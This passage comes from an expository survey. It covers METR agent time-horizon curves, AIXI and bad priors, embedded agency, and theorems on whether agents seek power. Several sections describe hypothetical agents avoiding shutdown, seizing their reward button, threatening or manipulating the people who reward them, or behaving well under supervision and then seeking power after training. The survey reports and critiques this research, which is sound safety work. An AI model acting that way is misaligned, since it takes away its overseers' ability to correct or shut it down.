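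Zhao illustrates this with a METR curve that has β = 0.8. At the 50% horizon, two runs of the same task both succeed 33% of the time if k is 0.8, 36% if k is 1 and 43% if k is 2, although all three values of k give the same single-run success rate at every task length. The more often runs of the same task have the same outcome, the more of the apparent fall in hazard comes from differences between tasks.

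In METR's data, repeated runs of an agent on the same task usually have the same outcome. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each of those tasks had a 50% chance of success, all six runs would have the same outcome on only about 3% of them. Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found that all runs had the same outcome in 83% of the combinations of agent and task in METR's data. That figure would be about 60% if runs were independent and success depended only on the agent and the task's length.

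As a rough check, suppose that GPT-5 succeeded on half of its runs at the tasks with mixed results. Two runs at a task near its horizon would then both succeed about 42% of the time. This is closer to the figure for a rising hazard than to the figure for a constant hazard, although GPT-5's curve is somewhat steeper than Zhao's. Zhao also cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría, which found that the 50% horizon shrinks by a factor of about 2.3 or 2.4 if an agent has to succeed four times in a row. With a constant hazard, it would shrink by a factor of four.

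### Results from METR's two sets of tasks

METR has released data from two suites of tasks. The original suite had 170 tasks, 14 of which lasted eight hours or more. In January 2026 METR enlarged it to 228 tasks, 31 of which were that long (METR, 2026). Zhao analysed both suites. The suites share 155 tasks and some runs, so they are not independent tests.

Zhao found no model in either suite whose repeated runs clearly indicated a falling hazard, though this does not rule one out. For the models with the longest horizons (at least 100 minutes), the runs often clearly indicated a rising hazard. The table counts those whose entire 95% interval was in the range for a rising hazard.

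| Data used | Older suite | Newer suite |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with times measured on people | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated times | too few data | 0 of 6 |

In the older suite, the best estimates of k for these five models ranged from about 2 to 4. In the newer suite, the result depends on where the human times came from. Using fewer tasks widens the intervals, so some loss of significance is unsurprising, but the estimates also changed. Across all the models Zhao could analyse in the newer suite, the median of 1/k, where 1 means a constant hazard, was 0.66 with all tasks, 0.78 with measured times only and 0.98 with estimated times only, though the last figure covers fewer models. Part of the apparent rise may therefore come from combining tasks whose lengths METR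 determined in different ways. Errors in the human times are another possible explanation, but Zhao could not establish either.

All of these results depend on assumptions that nobody can check with METR's data alone:

| What Zhao assumes | How it could be false | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of the same task succeed or fail independently | A faulty server spoils several runs at once | Hazard seems to rise |
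| Difficulty is spread in the same way at every length, and tasks of different lengths come from similar sources | Long tasks include more that are nearly impossible | Either direction |
| Reruns and the removal of faulty runs don't depend on how the agent did, or favour hard tasks more at some lengths than others | METR repeats hard tasks more often when they are long | Either direction |
| The recorded human times are accurate | The people METR timed were unusually slow on some tasks | Hazard seems to fall, or no effect |
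| Success follows METR's curve | Agents occasionally fail very easy tasks | Unknown |
| A long task behaves like a short one continued | Long tasks are of a different kind | The estimate no longer describes what happens within a task |

Zhao used pairs of runs from different batches because of the first assumption. Runs that start together may share a fault, and their agreement would then look like a difference between tasks. A direct test found no clear sign that runs in the same batch agree more, but the test was weak. In simulations with an extra correlation of 0.1, the test detected it at most 13% of the time.

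Estimating k also requires assuming the Weibull form within tasks, but Zhao proves that the direction of the hazard can be inferred without this assumption if the others hold. The intervals are not corrected for the number of models and variations tested. The work is a single-author preprint. Zhao says that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation and wrote the code, and that he checked the proofs and results himself. The central formula can be verified in a few lines, but the data analysis has many more steps and would benefit from independent repetition.

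### A long task as a short one continued

Zhao's last and most important assumption, which Hamilton and Ord also need, is that the first hour of an eight-hour task resembles a one-hour task. The curve describes what happens during a task only if this is true. No task in METR's data appears at two lengths, so the data can't show whether it is.

There are reasons to doubt it. METR's shortest tasks are single questions, and many of its longest are machine-learning research problems. Kwa and colleagues noticed a jump in success rates at about one minute, where one collection of tasks ends and another begins. METR also excludes tasks that people could split into independent pieces, which best fit Ord's picture of a chain. A typical long METR task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals new problems.

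Human time may be a poor measure of task length for an agent in any case. Nguyen and Fithian compared each task's estimated difficulty for AI systems with the time it took people. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. An agent with a constant hazard and a half-life of ten minutes would complete 87% of two-minute tasks but only 12% of thirty-minute ones. Because difficulty barely changed between those lengths, METR's data contradict Ord's first model in this range, whatever happens within tasks.

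Without the assumption, a k above 1 has a simpler interpretation. A task that takes a person twice as long may be more than twice as hard for an agent from the start, for instance because it requires an idea the agent lacks, so the agent's hazard need not rise as it works. Zhao accepts that METR's data are consistent with both this interpretation and compounding errors.

### Uses of the curves

The cause of the curves' shape matters little for predicting how an agent will do on another task from the same suite, since METR's curve and the Weibull curve both predict this well near the middle of the range. It matters more for improving the agent. If the hazard rises within tasks, it could help to divide the work and give each part a fresh start. If some tasks are beyond the agent, dividing them may achieve little, and trying again won't help much. GPT-5's pattern near its horizon implies that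 at least one of two runs succeeds about 58% of the time, compared with 75% if every task had a 50% chance.

Ord's formula still works for jobs that are separate. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and a user who needs several such jobs to succeed can multiply their probabilities of success, but she has to know how the jobs vary. In the two-group example with constant hazards, the agent completes 72% of one-hour tasks. It completes all of five randomly chosen tasks 19% of the time, but 37% of the time if the five are either all hard or all easy.

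One of Ord's conclusions holds for any curve. *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the web version of his essay, points out that reducing the hazard by the same factor at all times lengthens every horizon by that factor. Kwa and colleagues found that 50% horizons doubled every 207 days and 80% horizons every 204 days, so the whole curve seems to have stretched without changing shape. Extending this to 99% horizons would be risky because nobody has measured them.

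The longest 50% horizons are also uncertain. METR estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on its older suite, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. For Claude Opus 4.6 it estimated about 12 hours on the newer suite. Barry tested how sensitive that estimate was by changing the data so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. This change could only improve the model's record, but its estimated 50% horizon fell to 9 hours. Occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve flatter, which moved its midpoint towards longer tasks, where there were few data to constrain it. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it noted on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

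### Stopping the same task at several lengths

To test whether the hazard changes within a task, Zhao proposes running agents repeatedly on the same task at several lengths. Researchers could take a long programming project, define what a correct result looks like after one hour of human work, two hours, four hours and so on, and record how often an agent reaches each point. Because every comparison is within one task, differences between tasks can't produce a false trend.

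Suppose an agent completes the first hour's work in 80% of its runs. If its hazard is constant, it should complete the first two hours' work in 64% of them, compared with 71% if k is 0.6 and 41% if k is 2. A few dozen runs would usually be enough to tell 41% from 64%, but telling 64% from 71% would take several hundred. Researchers could also insert an error at one of the checkpoints and see whether the agent repairs it or makes more. Step-by-step experiments such as Sinha and colleagues' running sums have already done something similar for very simple tasks.

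Such projects may be hard to design. Programmers don't all build the parts of a program in the same order, so an agent could miss the two-hour checkpoint and still be on course to finish. It could also pass the checkpoint with a mistake that causes trouble only at hour six. The checkpoints would have to be stages that every good solution goes through. Tasks with such stages may be easier to divide than the debugging work that METR considers typical of long tasks.

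## AIXI: an ideal agent that stands outside its environment

Unlike the half-life curves, which describe how often agents fail, AIXI describes how an agent reasons. It is a mathematical definition of an agent that learns and plans with unlimited computing power. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). His *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) gives a gentler account and suggests that AIXI could serve as a definition of artificial intelligence. No program can calculate AIXI's choices exactly, but researchers use it to reason about what extremely capable agents would do.

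### Every computable world as a hypothesis

In each round, AIXI chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. AIXI tries to collect as much reward as possible by the last round, m. It doesn't know how the environment works, so it needs a prior over environments.

Hutter's prior covers every environment that a computer program could generate. The programs run on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Each program q that reads actions and prints observations and rewards is one hypothesis about the environment. If q is ℓ(q) bits long, its weight is 2^(−ℓ(q)), so each extra bit halves the weight. Ray Solomonoff had used the same idea in the 1960s to predict sequences.

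Now take a complete history of actions a, observations o and rewards r, from the first round to the last. Let M be the total weight of all programs that would print those observations and rewards in response to those actions:

M = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

In round k, AIXI takes the action

aₖ = arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) M

The formula is easiest to read from the right. M measures how plausible a history is, and programs that contradict what has already happened add nothing to M. The bracket is the reward still to come in that history. Each Σ sums over the environment's possible responses, and each max means AIXI is assumed to choose the best action available at that point. The arg max picks the action with the highest total.

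Suppose AIXI has two buttons, and only two programs fit everything it has seen. The left button always gives a reward of 0.5 under both programs. The right button always gives 0 under a 10-bit program and 1 under a 12-bit program. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. With two rounds left, pressing left twice yields 1, while trying the right button first yields 0.8 on average. With ten rounds left, trying the right button first yields 5.6 on average, while staying with the left button yields only 5. AIXI therefore explores when it has time to use what it learns, without a separate rule for exploration.

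### Learning without limits of computation

Hutter points out that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, but not artificial intelligence as a whole. Driving a car, for example, wouldn't become trivial, because nobody has stated precisely what good driving is. AIXI isolates how much an agent can learn from its data by leaving out how long the calculation takes. For example, AIXI could learn to read messages encrypted with RSA from very little data, because the rule for decrypting them is short. A real computer would have to find the prime factors of a huge number, which takes impractically long.

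Hutter also defined a version of AIXI with limits on computation, which considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most time t per round. It still needs time of the order of t × 2ˡ per round. With l = 100, enough for about a dozen characters of text, 2ˡ is already about 10³⁰.

Hutter claimed there are strong arguments that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". Whether it is unbiased depends on how one measures program length.

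### The constant that hardly matters for prediction

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. Any universal machine can run another's programs if a fixed translation program is put in front of them, so changing machines adds at most a constant to every length. Carlsmith notes in *Scheming AIs* that people often ignore the choice of machine for this reason, and says it is unclear when such constants matter. Hutter wrote that AIXI depends "slightly" on the choice. In Musgrave's terms, this is a claim of negligible effect, and whether it is true depends on what the prior is used for.

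For prediction, the claim holds in the long run. Suppose a forecaster uses Solomonoff's prior to predict a sequence of 0s and 1s that a 300-bit program generates. Each wrong prediction eliminates programs with at least half of the remaining weight. The true program is never eliminated, so the forecaster makes at most 300 errors. If the same program needs 400 bits on another machine, the limit is 400 errors. The difference is slight over a million digits, but it could be large over the first few hundred.

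This argument works because the forecaster sees the next digit whatever it predicted, so it eventually detects wrong programs. An agent, however, sees only the consequences of the actions it takes.

### A prior that keeps an agent from exploring

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, used this difference to construct a prior that AIXI can never correct. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let the value of a policy be its average reward, with later rewards discounted. Choose any computable policy π, a small number ε, and an ordinary universal prior, whose predictions we can call ξ. Then define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent departs from it. Leike and Hutter call this "hell". The new prior is

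ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

The prior still gives some weight to every computable environment, as a universal prior must. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ make the same predictions, so nothing the agent sees can change their relative weights. The agent therefore continues to believe in ν with probability 1/(1 + ε), and any action that departs from π is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. If the agent expects more than ε from following π, it keeps following π and never finds out whether hell exists.

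In the two-button example, suppose the right button actually gives a reward of 1, π is "always press left", and ε is 0.05. The agent is 95% sure that pressing the right button would end all reward, so it values that button at no more than 0.048, compared with 0.5 for the left one, and presses left forever. More time doesn't help as it did before, because the expected punishment would also last longer.

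The constant is small because the new prior keeps a fortieth of the ordinary prior's weight, which is like making every program about five bits longer. A forecaster with this prior would make at most about five extra errors, but the agent permanently loses half its possible reward. Requiring that the chosen machine and a standard one can each imitate the other with a short translation program would not exclude the bad prior when π is simple. Leike and Hutter add that this requirement only moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine.

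They also show that an AIXI with one prior can score close to the minimum on a measure of intelligence based on a different prior. If the measure uses a suitable prior, even an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. They conclude that AIXI is "a relative theory", which contradicts the claim that it is unbiased.

These results show that bad priors exist, but not how likely a designer is to choose one. Leike and Hutter regard their machines as unnatural, though nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. The trap also depends on punishment that can't be undone. If every environment the agent considers lets it recover from any mistake, and the agent looks further and further ahead, it eventually learns to act well.

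An agent can also overcome a bad prior if something makes it explore. Tor Lattimore designed an agent whose average performance approaches the best possible for any choice of machine. But it has to take actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous, and sometimes it will be right. A commenter in the forum discussion *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid* suggests a learning phase in which an operator overrides the agent and forces it to try different actions. This would work for the two buttons, but in general the operator wouldn't know how long the phase should last, because whenever it ends, a prior could predict punishment that starts only later. The operator would also have to know which actions are safe to force.

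### When the agent is part of the world

AIXI is also separate from the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares it to Alexei, a video game player who interacts with the game only through a screen and a controller. His mind is large enough to hold every game he might be playing, and nothing in the game can alter his brain. The paper contrasts him with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. A real AI agent is like Emmy because it runs on a computer that other things in the world can affect.

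Emmy can be damaged, but AIXI's formula has a max for every future round, so it assumes that AIXI will always be there to choose the best action. The formula can represent an action after which all rewards stop, but not one that changes how AIXI makes later choices. An agent may also learn about a danger too late to avoid it. Hutter gives the example of a robot that works perfectly until its battery is nearly empty and then stops before it can learn to recharge. He concludes that such a robot needs some built-in abilities, just as animals have reflexes.

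The reward channel is also part of the world. If people reward AIXI by pressing a button, Demski and Garrabrant argue, it would try to take control of the button, since this produces more reward than working out what people want. It might behave well until it had the chance. Hutter also expected intelligent agents to manipulate or threaten the people who reward them. But he thought that where the reward serves survival, AIXI would probably not tamper with it, just as most people avoid hard drugs. That argument works only if tampering puts future reward at risk. If AIXI can secure both the channel and its own survival, tampering scores higher under the formula, because r is whatever number arrives. AIXI can reach this conclusion without knowing that it is part of the world, as long as it knows that some actions affect the button.

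Demski and Garrabrant describe a remedy from Daniel Dewey, in which the agent uses its current utility function to judge the predicted outcomes of its plans. A plan to seize the button then scores badly, because the agent is no longer maximising the button's future signal. Somebody still has to specify the utility function. If the agent learns that function from people, it may try to change them so that they are easier to satisfy.

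Emmy's model of the world has to fit inside her head, which is smaller than the world. Many guarantees about Bayesian learning assume realizability, meaning that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses. AIXI considers only computable environments, but it is not computable itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI therefore has no hypothesis that exactly describes a world containing another AIXI.

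Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that heads comes up a quarter of the time or three quarters of the time. Each head triples the odds in favour of three quarters, and each tail divides them by three. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, so the agent is almost certain of one false hypothesis, at odds of about 3¹⁰⁰ to one. If it keeps tossing, it will switch between the two hypotheses forever. The agent's forecasts are never much worse than those of the better hypothesis, and AIXI has a similar guarantee against every computable predictor. But according to Demski and Garrabrant, existing proofs that AIXI acts well all need realizability.

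Even accurate self-knowledge can lead an agent to choose badly. Suppose an agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and searches for proofs about what each choice would lead to. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. So if the agent takes the $5, the sentence "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true. Demski and Garrabrant describe a simple program of this kind that, given enough time, finds a proof of this sentence and takes the $5 because of it. AIXI avoids the problem because it treats its actions as coming from outside the world, like Alexei's button presses.

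### Optimising a toy world

Some researchers have proposed building a real agent that is nearly as separate from the world as AIXI. The agent would optimise a simulated toy world with physics similar to ours, and engineers would copy its designs. If we think of the agent as a program trying to put a physical computer into a certain state, it has a reason to hack other computers for more processing power. But if it is a mathematical process that cares only about another mathematical process, it would have no reason to interfere with us, because nothing it could do to our world would change that second process.

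Critics doubt that a capable agent would remain so detached. While searching for useful models of the toy world, it might find one that includes the physical computer running the simulation. If it tested this model by exploiting a leak, the test would succeed, because the simulation does run on that computer. Critics also point to leaks that designers failed to foresee. Quantum cryptography is secure in theory, but a flaw in early devices let attackers siphon off part of the signal. An evolutionary algorithm meant to design an oscillator instead built a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers.

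Supporters reply that leaks out of the toy world, which already happen when people read the results, don't matter if the agent has no reason to use them. Leaks into the toy world would matter, they say, but error correction might make the hardware reliable enough to prevent them. Supporters add that the algorithm would not have built a radio if it had tested its circuits in a computer model, where there would have been no nearby signals to pick up.

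The supporters' argument is sound for the mathematical agent, but the physical program may behave differently, depending on how developers choose it. If they keep whichever program gets the best measured results, they may choose one that exploits a leak. The supporters also identified the danger that a design could contain another agent. That agent might work out whether it was in the simulation, and behave well there but not after engineers built the design.

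### Versions of AIXI inside the world

Other researchers have changed the definition of AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study the most direct change, which they call joint AIXI, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Joint AIXI uses one universal prior for the whole history, including the agent's own actions, so the rules that explain its observations can also explain its actions. Researchers had usually assumed this would fail but had not proved it.

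Wyeth and Hutter proved that joint AIXI can fail in a very simple environment, where the reward copies the agent's last action, 0 or 1. For some sequences of actions, it never settles on predicting that the reward will match the action. But no program can generate those sequences, and in the proof an adversary chooses them. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and might never produce such a sequence, so nobody knows whether it would fail in use. Wyeth and Hutter also proved that joint AIXI learns any deterministic environment, whatever the actions, if its probabilities are rescaled to add up to one at each step.

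A more elaborate version uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. It answers at random where a definite answer would create a paradox. Agents with access to the oracle can include one another among their hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach, partly because an algorithm can approximate the agent more closely over time. But the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat an opportunity to improve itself.

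In 2012 Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went much further and described an agent as just a collection of bits in the program that runs the world. This description seems to cover every problem that embedded agents face. But Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

### A model of agents or a plan for building one

Demski and Garrabrant's objection to AIXI is that embedded agents have to solve problems that AIXI doesn't face, in addition to solving AIXI's problems approximately. More computing power may make an embedded agent's predictions more like AIXI's, but it will never make the agent larger than the world that contains it. Demski and Garrabrant don't object to AIXI merely because it is uncomputable. They imagine a programmer complaining that nobody could ever run a theorist's model, and they side with the theorist, who answers that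 the model is for understanding something that also happens in programs people can run.

The forum essay *Modeling versus Implementation* distinguishes theories for modeling agents from theories meant to become working programs. It uses AIXI as a model. AIXI is uncertain about the world but has no computational limits, which seems roughly right for an agent much more intelligent than anything it has to deal with. The essay concludes that such an agent would probably seize control of the reward mechanism if it pursued reward. Its author is fairly comfortable using abstract models to predict why a safety plan would fail, but thinks that showing a plan would work requires more.

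One commenter on *Modeling versus Implementation* describes a spectrum from proofs about the exact code of an AI system to models like AIXI, which hardly resemble the code. The commenter wants safety arguments to be as close to the code as possible and warns modellers not to assume away the core of the problem, but accepts that abstract models can show how a threat might arise. Another commenter disputes the essay's claim that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Demski and Garrabrant worked, intended to build agents from its theories, and says its researchers were mainly trying to find out what they didn't understand.

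It is reasonable to trust AIXI more when it reveals a problem with a safety plan than when it reveals none, provided the problem doesn't depend on powers that real agents lack. For example, AIXI could defeat a plan that relied on encryption, but this would tell us little about an agent that can't factor large numbers. An agent could seize its reward button without unlimited computation, but only if it plans to maximise reward. *Modeling versus Implementation* acknowledges that standard reinforcement learning differs here, because it uses reward during training and the trained system then carries out learned behaviour. The bad-prior result doesn't depend on reward buttons or unlimited computation. Leike and Hutter note that it applies to Bayesian reinforcement learners generally, so a much weaker agent could also avoid the one action that would show its expectation of harm was wrong.

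## Whether agents seek power: optimal policies, trained policies and reflection

AIXI would take control of its reward button because reward is its goal. Stephen Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell predict more broadly that highly intelligent agents will seek power whatever their final goals, since staying switched on and controlling resources would help with almost any goal. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. Sceptics such as LeCun think the prediction attributes human instincts to machines. Researchers have since studied it in a series of models, several of which include something that an earlier one left out.

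### Counting the rewards that favour staying on

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) made the prediction precise in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent acts in a world with a finite number of states and always observes its current state. It follows the best possible policy for its reward function, which gives each state a number. They asked how many of the possible reward functions make a given action best.

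Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown or stay on and settle permanently into one of three jobs. Its goal is to maximize its average reward over an unlimited future, so only the state it ends up in matters. Four different rewards, such as 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, can be assigned to shutdown and the three jobs in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of these and a job gets it in the other 18, so staying on is best in three quarters of the cases. The fraction is the same for rewards drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

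Turner and colleagues prove the general result with a symmetry argument. If a reward function makes shutdown best, swapping shutdown's reward with that of one of the jobs gives a new reward function that makes that job best. Every reward function that makes shutdown best therefore has a partner that makes staying on best, and no two share a partner, because undoing the swap recovers the original. So among all the rearrangements of any reward function, those that make shutdown best can never outnumber those that make something else best. The example has three jobs to swap with, which gives the ratio of three to one.

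"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines an agent's power in a state as, roughly, the average reward it could earn from then on by acting optimally, averaged again over a range of reward functions. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the agent's power is 1/2 after shutdown, when only one state is available, and 3/4 if it stays on, because it can then choose the best of three states, whose reward averages 3/4.

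The action that gives more power is not always best for more reward functions. Suppose one road leads directly to two destinations, and another leads to a third destination and, by a longer route, to the first two. The second road gives more power, 3/4 against 2/3, but it is a detour for two reward functions out of three. Staying on is also no longer best for most reward functions if the agent cares only about its very next reward, because it then has no reason to keep its options open.

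The theorem treats shutdown like any other single state in which an agent could remain forever. The agent also avoids any given job under three quarters of the reward assignments. The result therefore depends on how finely the modeller divides the world into states. If the modeller split shutdown into six states, for example by where the robot stopped, and gave each an independent reward, staying on would be best in only three cases out of nine. Turner and colleagues note that models of an agent's task often represent shutdown by terminal states, but the modeller chooses how many to include.

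"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" concludes that agents that maximise average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them, if they physically could. It also says that this doesn't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power, because most real tasks hide some information from the agent and learned policies are rarely optimal. A footnote adds that the paper's claims about "most" reward functions count every rearrangement of the rewards equally, although some may be much more likely than others, and AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

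### A bonus for shutting down

To see how much that footnote matters, suppose training adds a bonus b, between 0 and 1, to the agent's reward for shutdown, and the four rewards are otherwise uniform. If shutdown's own reward is x, it beats all three jobs with probability (x + b)³, or with certainty once x + b reaches 1. Averaging over x gives the chance that shutdown is best:

b + (1 − b⁴)/4

| Bonus for shutdown | Shutdown is best, 3 jobs | Shutdown is best, 99 jobs |
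|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 35% | 11% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 51% |
| 0.75 | 92% | 76% |

With three jobs, the majority flips when the bonus is about 0.25, a quarter of the reward range. With 99 jobs, it flips at 0.49. A bonus of 0.5 is enough to flip it however many jobs there are, because no job can be worth more than 1.

That ceiling is also an idealisation. If the rewards follow a bell curve, the bonus has to be about 0.8 standard deviations with three jobs and 2.5 with 99, and it keeps growing as more jobs become available. So whether moderate training could outweigh a very large number of options depends on how extreme the agent's rewards can be, much as the effect of optimising a proxy depends on the tail of its error.

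The theorem still holds when shutdown earns a bonus, because it also counts the arrangements in which a job earns the bonus instead. But developers who train an agent to accept shutdown do not choose among these arrangements at random. The theorem describes an agent whose goals are completely unknown, so predicting what a trained agent will do also requires estimating how much training changed its goals, and in what direction.

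### Ngo's objection to optimal agents

In an online exchange with Turner, the AI researcher Richard Ngo criticised a different idealisation, the optimal policy. In anything like the real world, such a policy would be impossibly complicated and would take infinite computation to find. Ngo accepted that models simplify, but he thought an optimal policy is a different kind of thing from a skilled agent, more like a cheat sheet that lists the right action for every situation. He compared it to Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that holds conversations by looking up each reply in a huge table. Few people would study Blockhead to learn about intelligence. If Ngo is right, the optimal agent resembles Norton's infinite cylinder, a limiting case whose properties differ from those of the finite things that approach it.

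Turner replied that the model helps to rule things out. He couldn't predict how Garry Kasparov would open a chess game, but he was sure Kasparov wouldn't let him win in two moves. Likewise, people can see that avoiding shutdown would help an agent achieve most goals, so a much more intelligent agent could see it too, even if it were far from optimal. Turner agreed that some inferences from optimal policies to real agents are bad. If a very intricate series of actions gave unlimited power, an optimal agent would perform it at once, but a real agent might never discover it.

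This is a good answer to the objection about computation, since it takes very little reasoning to see that an agent can't finish a job once it is off. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, generalized the answer by dropping the assumption that the agent is optimal. They require only that its way of choosing be retargetable, which roughly means that rearranging the rewards can change what it chooses. Suppose the agent picks the best of the four outcomes 70% of the time and otherwise picks any of the four at random. It stays on 92.5% of the time when a job is best and 22.5% of the time when shutdown is best, and a job is still best in 18 of the 24 assignments. The prediction therefore holds even with a good deal of error in how the agent chooses, though it is much more sensitive to a bias in what the agent wants.

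Ngo also objected that the goals agents learn may be quite unlike reward functions, and retargetability does not remove this objection. For instance, neural networks might readily learn to follow rules but rarely learn to plan towards outcomes. Agents could then score well in training on almost any reward without acquiring a reason to seek power. Turner agreed that this matters. He said that the theorems help to rule out behaviours if we assume the agent pursues the reward it was trained on, and that people should also consider which policies training tends to produce.

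Ngo accepted that agents might seek power but doubted that optimal policies were the way to show it. He later set out his own argument in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), which starts from the goals that training is likely to produce. It argues that many goals give an agent reasons to seek power, and that training would reinforce the goals that do. A policy with broad, misaligned goals would behave well while it expected supervisors to penalise misbehaviour, earn high reward as a result, and seek power more directly after training. The argument applies to agents that aren't optimal, but only if their goals extend beyond their immediate task.

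### Reward as a training signal

Turner came to doubt that maximising an objective is a good way to think about the agents people want to build. On the podcast AXRP (2021) he called it "an unnatural or improper frame", partly because of his own results on power-seeking. Those results apply to agents that compare all the outcomes they could bring about and pick the best by some rule.

In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner goes further and argues that we shouldn't expect training on a reward to produce an agent that wants reward. In the simplest kinds of reinforcement learning, the training algorithm makes the network more likely to repeat what it did before a high reward. This changes the agent's habits of thought, but nothing in the procedure requires the agent to care about reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward without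 completing the task over completing the task without reward. If the task is to eat pizza, for example, a reward optimiser would give up the pizza to get the reward. He argues that even very capable trained agents won't be reward optimisers by default.

In 2023 Turner added a note that the essay concerns model-free policy-gradient training, in which the agent learns what to do without learning a model that predicts the consequences. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, which asks for proofs or experiments, cites the writer Gwern's view that reward is the target of a broad range of other algorithms, including AlphaZero, the board-game program that searches ahead for winning moves. On this view, people fall back on model-free learning when they can't yet do anything smarter, so the algorithms outside the essay's scope may matter more.

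People have also asked Turner whether language models that cheat on tests refute his view. He answers that such cheating concerns a different meaning of "reward". A model that writes the expected answers into a program has found an unintended solution to the task, but it need not have been trying to maximize its reward. If he is right, a count of reward functions doesn't directly describe trained agents. The count would have to cover the goals that agents learn.

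### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, extended the theorem to learned goals. They assume that an agent learns a goal in training, represented as its own reward function, and that everything it did in training was optimal for that goal. Usually many goals meet this condition. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels where a coin always lay at the far end, so reaching the coin and reaching the end both fitted the training perfectly. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

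Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. They assume that during training it never saw shutdown or any other state it can now reach. Rearranging the rewards of these states therefore leaves its training behaviour optimal, and the swapping argument works as before. The agent gets the reward for shutdown only once, but it can collect the rewards of some other states repeatedly. If it can collect more than one visit's worth of discounted reward from each of n states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals make it avoid shutdown, which is 90% for nine such states.

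How patient the agent must be depends on the state. Suppose it can visit a state only on every tenth step, and each step's delay multiplies a reward by γ. The visits are then worth γ⁹ + γ¹⁹ + γ²⁹ + …, which is more than the value of one immediate visit if γ is above about 0.93. A less patient agent would have fewer states to swap with, so the guaranteed majority would be smaller.

The model adds training back, but in a way that prevents it from affecting the answer. The agent never encountered shutdown in training, so training could not have given it a preference about shutdown. If developers include shutdown in the training and reward the agent for accepting it, the swaps no longer all fit the data, and something like the bonus b appears. A bonus could also appear without such training if networks carry preferences over from familiar situations to new ones, because the learned goal would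 then not be a random choice among those that fit. The simplifying assumptions that Krakovna and Kramar list include the random choice of goal, the complete break between old and new states, and rewards that are never negative. The last assumption matters because an agent that expected only losses would gain by shutting down.

### How much convergence predicts

Several philosophers have asked how much follows from the mathematics even if it is right. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also supposes that an agent's desires are random, and finds that a rational agent would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, and keep more choices open later. He concludes that these biases at best weakly support Bostrom's claim that superintelligence would by default lead to catastrophe. A bias may be too small to predict what any particular agent will do. An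 agent is biased in Gallow's sense whether it avoids shutdown under 51% of possible goals or 99%.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the convergence thesis but doubts that it usually predicts much. One option gives an agent more power than another if it lets the agent do everything the other allows and more. Often neither option does, and then the thesis predicts nothing. For example, a trading agent might have to choose between more capital and better information, each of which would suit some goals better. The thesis predicts more when an agent could gain absolute or nearly absolute power, because almost any other option would let it do less. So the thesis may be least informative about the ordinary choices in which people could test it.

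Other criticisms concern what rationality requires. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that an instrumentally rational agent need not preserve its goals. This doesn't contradict Gallow, who found only a tendency, but it undermines the idea that an agent would be making a mistake if it let people change its goals. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, says that the argument for instrumental convergence needs an account of what it is for an action to promote a goal, and that neither a probability-based nor a fit-based account supports dangerous convergence.

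### Motivations that training keeps

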